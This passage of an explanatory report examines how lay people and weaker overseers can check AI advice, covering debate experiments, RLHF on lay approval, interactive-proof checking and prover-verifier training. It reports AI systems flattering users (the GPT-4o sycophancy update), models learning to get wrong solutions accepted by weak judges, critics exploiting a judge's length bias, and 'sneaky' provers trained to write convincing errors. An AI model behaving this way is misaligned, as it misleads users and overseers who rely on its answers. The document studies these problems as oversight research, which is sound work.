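Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, and the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was far more accurate when the argument for the true claim came first rather than second, so its judgments seem to have depended on the order of the arguments as much as their content. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debates had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

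*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a plausible account of when an AI judge benefits from debate. One AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and another critiques it. The critic isn't assigned a side, so it can agree with the proposer, which makes the setup more like a second opinion than a debate. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models the researchers tested. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the proposer.

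The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the judges mostly summarised the critic's view rather than checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the need to check objections is a problem for lay users. A patient can check an objection such as "this dose is higher than the one on your packet", but if the objection is that their symptoms fit a blood clot better than a pulled muscle, they can only decide which AI to believe.

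Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. If that holds for people, a health chatbot could provide most of the benefit of a debate by showing one independent criticism beside its answer.

### How a lay user differs from an expert overseer

The results of these experiments may not apply directly to patients. The experiments put lay people in the expert's place, which differs from a patient's position in important ways.

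A lay user hears from one adviser, as a judge does in consultancy, but the user's adviser is usually trying to be right. Following a consultant blindly gives 50% accuracy, while following Recchia and colleagues' chatbots gave 75%, so the consultancy results make a lay user's prospects look worse than they are. Researchers still have reason to study consultancy, because an overseer may one day face a model that is trying to mislead them. A patient using an ordinary chatbot mostly faces honest mistakes, and an opposing argument would presumably help most in the minority of cases where the chatbot is wrong.

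A patient could get such an argument today by asking a chatbot to make the best case against its own advice, though no experiment described here tested this with patients. Both sides would rely on what the patient had typed, and in the Oxford trial people often left out the symptom that mattered. An opponent that also asked about missing symptoms would be more useful.

Patients and overseers who train an AI need different levels of accuracy. A patient makes one decision and bears the consequences, while an overseer makes thousands of judgments, none of which matters much alone. A patient who is right 60% of the time about whether to go to hospital does only slightly better than chance. But if 101 judges with the same accuracy vote on one answer and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A ten-point rise in accuracy from reading a debate could therefore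 be valuable in training but nearly useless to a patient.

People's errors, however, are often not independent. If most judges share a false belief or fall for the same style of argument, adding more judges doesn't help, and the AI will learn the shared mistake. An overseer can therefore tolerate a lot of random error but very little bias, while either one harms a patient.

The most important difference between a lay user and an expert overseer is that someone else usually knows the answer to the lay user's question. A nurse can judge a chatbot's advice about chest pain when the patient can't, and the obstacle is cost, distance or a waiting list. It would be odd to offer the patient a debate between two chatbots when a ten-minute phone call with a nurse would settle the matter. The expert overseer has no one more knowledgeable to ask. In the experiment on skin disease, physicians resisted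 the AI's wrong answers mainly when they already knew the right ones, and an overseer of AI that surpasses every expert would often lack that knowledge.

Some lay users are in a position closer to the overseer's than this suggests. No expert could have told the Kenyan milk seller for certain which change would bring customers back, and some patients have illnesses that several doctors have failed to explain. Better access to experts solves only part of the problem for these people. Debate might help them, if only by showing how strong the case for the other answer is.

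### Training AI on lay people's approval

Overseers can face the same problem as lay users, because developers use people's approval to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are right.

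Suppose a chatbot can either reassure a worried patient or advise them to see a doctor that day. Of the patients it reassures, 90% press thumbs-up, compared with 70% of those it tells to see a doctor. The reassurance is dangerously wrong for one patient in 20, but that patient pressed thumbs-up the evening they read it, before they could know it was wrong. A developer who trains on these ratings will get a more reassuring chatbot.

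The study of appointment preparation gives some reason to worry about this, because patients' ratings there were a poor guide to clinicians' ratings.

The best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is now in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. People accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about stories before training and 65.1% after it with one reward model, and 46.7% before and 70.2% after with another. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For example, the trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people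 tried.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original paper's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The code cut the stories so short that in roughly 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model was never given the story. A model that can't work out the right answer can improve its score only by making its answer sound correct.

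When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward and accuracy no longer conflicted. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, but the original figures are now poor evidence about what happens when paid raters have the information they need.

The reward model in the faulty experiment scored answers without seeing the story, much as a patient might rate a diagnosis without knowing any medicine. The result is still weak evidence about lay feedback. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but it did not become more persuasive and less accurate, as the original had. A medical chatbot also usually has the knowledge that the model given truncated stories lacked.

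Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger. They distinguish paid raters from ordinary users and point out that training on users' feedback has already led a commercial system to mislead people. The clearest public example of such training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and "urging impulsive actions".

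OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal, according to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked it in trials against the old version, and the company released it. The few paid testers were right to be uneasy, but the much larger number of satisfied users outweighed them.

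OpenAI's account describes flattery and emotional validation, and doesn't show that the update made the model give more wrong answers about, say, drug doses. But a model that learns to validate a user's doubts will also tend to agree with a patient who has decided that their symptoms are nothing serious, and the patient is likely to give that answer a thumbs-up.

Debate might reduce the problem by giving the rater a critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solution correct. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%,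 so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

The decline matters more than the two-point difference in the peaks. A developer can see accuracy falling in mathematics and stop, but when the advice is about a patient's symptoms, there may be nobody checking the answers, and the developer would see only the rising approval.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, and they think a critic trained without some such restriction will probably learn to fool the judge. A critic trained to win over human raters could exploit their weaknesses too, and could learn to frighten patients as easily as a chatbot learns to reassure them.

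For most medical advice, developers have a simpler option than debate. They can ask patients whether an answer was clear, ask doctors whether it was right, and follow up later to learn what the illness was. If the AI knows more than any doctor, an overseer can still wait for the outcome, but for some decisions that will be too late.

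## A checking procedure for people who know less than the AI

People can often check part of an argument they could not have produced. Someone who has never organised a conference can still see that a speaker is scheduled for two sessions at once. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks like this justifies accepting an AI's whole claim. They borrow the idea from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

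### How the procedure works

Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI has written:

1. The AI claims that the schedule has no conflicts. This claim stays fixed during the review, and a revised schedule would need a new one.
2. The organiser lists everything that must hold if the claim is true, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organiser does this before the conversation starts, so the AI can't influence the list.
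3. The organiser picks one item at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
4. The organiser compares these entries with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim.
5. If the check passes, the organiser picks again, and accepts the claim once enough checks have passed. Running out of time first also means rejecting it.

The organiser can ask the AI for explanations along the way, but these don't count as evidence. In consultancy, where a judge questions a single AI, the AI can persuade the judge to accept its answer.

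The procedure can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and the person sets a limit for each error in advance. Extra checks make it less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, because each check is another chance to reject it by mistake.

Three probabilities determine how many checks to do. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, *c* the chance that the person does a check correctly, and *a* the chance that the AI supplies what the check needs. If these stay the same throughout, then after *n* checks:

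- a false claim gets through with probability at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ
- a true claim is accepted with probability at least (*a·c*)ⁿ

The limit on false claims holds even if the AI is trying to deceive the person, as long as *q* and *c* are right. *q* has to hold whatever the AI answers, which is why the organiser picks items at random. The value of *c* is harder to justify. It has to hold even when the AI presents accurate details in a confusing way, so a study showing that people do such checks correctly 98% of the time on average would not be enough.

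### Two worked examples

The following illustrative examples assume that the AI always supplies the right details, and they ignore slips that let a false claim through.

Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time. A false claim then passes five checks with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1%. If the person does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Both results are fairly good for five small checks. Accounting for the person's mistakes would raise a false claim's chance of passing only to about 3.5%.

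If the claim has 20 requirements and one is broken, a random check misses the broken one 95% of the time. It takes 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the false claim below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%), which is nearly three times as much work as reading all 20 requirements once. A true claim would pass all 59 checks only about 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹).

The number of broken requirements makes a huge difference:

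| Broken requirements out of 20 | Checks needed to get below 5% | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 30% |
| 5 | 11 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 90% |

Random checks work well when an error affects many of the parts that a person can check. But the person doesn't know how many parts are affected, so they have to plan for only one affected part unless something about the task guarantees more.

Reading all 20 once is better than 59 random picks, but a true claim still passes only 67% of the time. It would be sensible to repeat any failed check before rejecting the claim. If slips are independent, about 99% of true claims would then pass, and a false claim with one broken requirement would pass at most 4% of the time. Repeating a check doesn't help someone who has misunderstood it, because they will make the same mistake again.

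Zhang and colleagues find the same problem in their own example, a ten-session conference with 100 requirements. An organiser who does each check correctly 90% of the time would need 332 random checks. If the organiser picks at random only a fifth of the time and follows up on suspicious entries the rest of the time, the number rises to 1,663, because only the random picks have a guaranteed chance of finding a conflict.

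Some tasks have an exact test in which a single error shows up in many of the possible checks. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and gives the answer C. The person tosses a coin for each column of C and adds up the columns that come up heads. They then add up the same columns of B and multiply A by that sum, which takes far less work than multiplying the whole tables. The result should match the sum of the columns from C. If one number in C is wrong, the two differ whenever its column is included, which is half the time. Several wrong numbers are at least as easy to catch.

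For tables with 20 rows and 20 columns, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests meet a 5% limit on accepting false claims, while doing the whole multiplication once does not. This result depends on how hard they assume people find the full multiplication. If it is half as hard, doing it once meets the limit too.

### Which advice a lay user can check

Most advice mixes claims that a lay user can check with claims that they can't:

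| Kind of advice | Can check | Can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Whether the dose matches the leaflet | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Legal | Whether a cited case is in a database | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Business | Whether a discount still leaves a profit on each sale | Whether the discount will attract customers |

This method works particularly well for catching invented legal cases. The lawyer on Reddit who had ten cases, nine of them invented, could have exposed the problem by looking up any two. If only one had been invented, the lawyer would have had to look up all ten to be sure of finding it, which is still manageable.

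A check against a record is only as reliable as the record, and the official manuals ASHABot drew on sometimes disagreed. A leaflet can also be right in general but wrong for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. It may include a warning about this, but patients can apply the warning only if they know they have a kidney problem.

The procedure doesn't work for a diagnosis, even though a diagnosis is either true or false, because a wrong one can pass every check the patient is able to do. A patient with a dangerous headache can confirm that they slept badly and stared at a screen all day, and both facts fit the harmless explanation. In the formula, *q* is then 1, so passing any number of checks is no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

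A forecast can't be checked against a record until the event has happened. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that some personal questions never have an observable right answer, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such questions from their method.

When people have no good way to test advice, they may use a poor substitute. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants judged a chatbot partly by whether it talked like their doctor and whether the conversation ended in a prescription. Advice to rest did not seem like treatment to them. They could easily check for a prescription, but they could not tell from it whether the advice was right.

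Another obstacle is that the person may not know all the requirements to check. A conference organiser knows what counts as a conflict, but a patient doesn't know everything that must hold for a medicine to be safe. If the AI writes the list of requirements, it may leave out the one that its own advice breaks. A pharmacist could instead write one list for each common medicine, and thousands of patients could use it to check the AI's advice themselves. This would take far less of the pharmacist's time than reviewing every conversation.

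When an exact test exists, software can often run it for the user. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* describes automated protocols that accept a false claim less than once in eight million attempts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also uses an algorithm as the verifier and consults a human only occasionally. But it defines what is correct by the human's judgments, which makes little sense when a patient is judging a diagnosis.

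### Simulations without people

Nobody has yet tested whether people can do the checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model defended its answers to hard multiple-choice questions while another, usually weaker, model questioned it.

On a set of 198 science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the verifier, accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Its calibrated trust, the difference between these two rates, was 52 points. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which first reported these runs, attributes the poor result on the harder test to the verifier's lack of knowledge about the subject. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions, with the verifier accepting 73% of correct answers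 and 37% of wrong ones.

In a separate test, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of those answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model.

These results don't test the procedure, because the verifier had no set list of checks, had no rule for how many had to pass, and could accept an answer without asking anything. But the results do suggest that asking questions is of little use to someone who can't judge the replies.

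Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with people that would compare one large check, a set of small checks with all the evidence supplied, and the same small checks with evidence supplied on request. This would show whether the conversation with the AI adds anything. It may not, since a person can test the multiplied tables without asking the AI any questions.

### Training AI to write checkable answers

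Developers could also train AI to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a much larger model in two roles. In the helpful role, they rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the small model. In the "sneaky" role, they rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the small model. They repeated this over several rounds, each time training the small model on the larger one's latest solutions.

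The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the large model only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. Training it to give checkable answers made people faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those it had written before any of this training, although it now solved many more problems. The training for checkable answers therefore mostly kept the solutions from becoming harder to check as the model improved.

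The model trained this way solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that developers can avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form.

The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired or learned as they went. But a developer who trains a model this way also produces a version that is good at writing convincing mistakes.

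School mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, because most adults can check each step if they have time. A clearer explanation of a diagnosis doesn't give a patient the medical knowledge to judge it. The training also needs problems with known answers.

Ordinary training probably won't make answers checkable by accident. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found almost no relationship between the scores reward models give a piece of reasoning and how useful that reasoning is to a weaker AI.

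### Making people pause

A checkable answer helps only people who check it. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and most said they verified answers at least some of the time. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) observed what people did and found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot.

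Labels showing the AI's confidence may not encourage checking either. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Citations can also make people more confident in wrong answers, as they did for the physicians in the skin disease experiment.

Some designers force people to stop and think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. People over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when they simply saw its explanations. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

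Later results are less encouraging. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three designs of this kind failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. Before accepting the work, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both.

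According to the paper's summary, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But none of the three versions did significantly better than having no questions, and the assumptions group beat only the group that considered changes to the plan. The paper's accuracy results also conflict, since the assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the simple comparison and the lowest after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks.

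Other designs slow people down more crudely. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six designs with 24 people. One made participants hold down four keys at once to read a reply, and another made them write at least 20 words before getting one. All six made the writing tasks slower and more tiring, and made people feel that the result was more their own. The study didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

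People can also pause over an AI's advice without checking it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of long hesitation before writing to the AI only among people who relied on it too much. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but several discussed their doubts with the AI instead of looking elsewhere, and one reported that "it convinced me".

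Checking has to be easy as well. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Similarly, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests that sources help by making an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make a wrong answer feel complete. The review also finds some promise in telling people where a particular system tends to fail, so they know what to check.

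Showing people the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that split an AI's answers into separate claims and linked each to its evidence. People trusted the AI less, but did not rely on it significantly less in their work. In a small study of *VArify* (2026), which shows the evidence before the answer, one participant used it as intended, but another found the sequence confusing.

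A health app could combine a pause with an easy check by asking patients to type in the maximum dose from the leaflet before it shows its recommendation. The app could then stop if its recommended dose exceeds that maximum. Patients would only need to find and copy a number, although those who can't read the leaflet would still need help.
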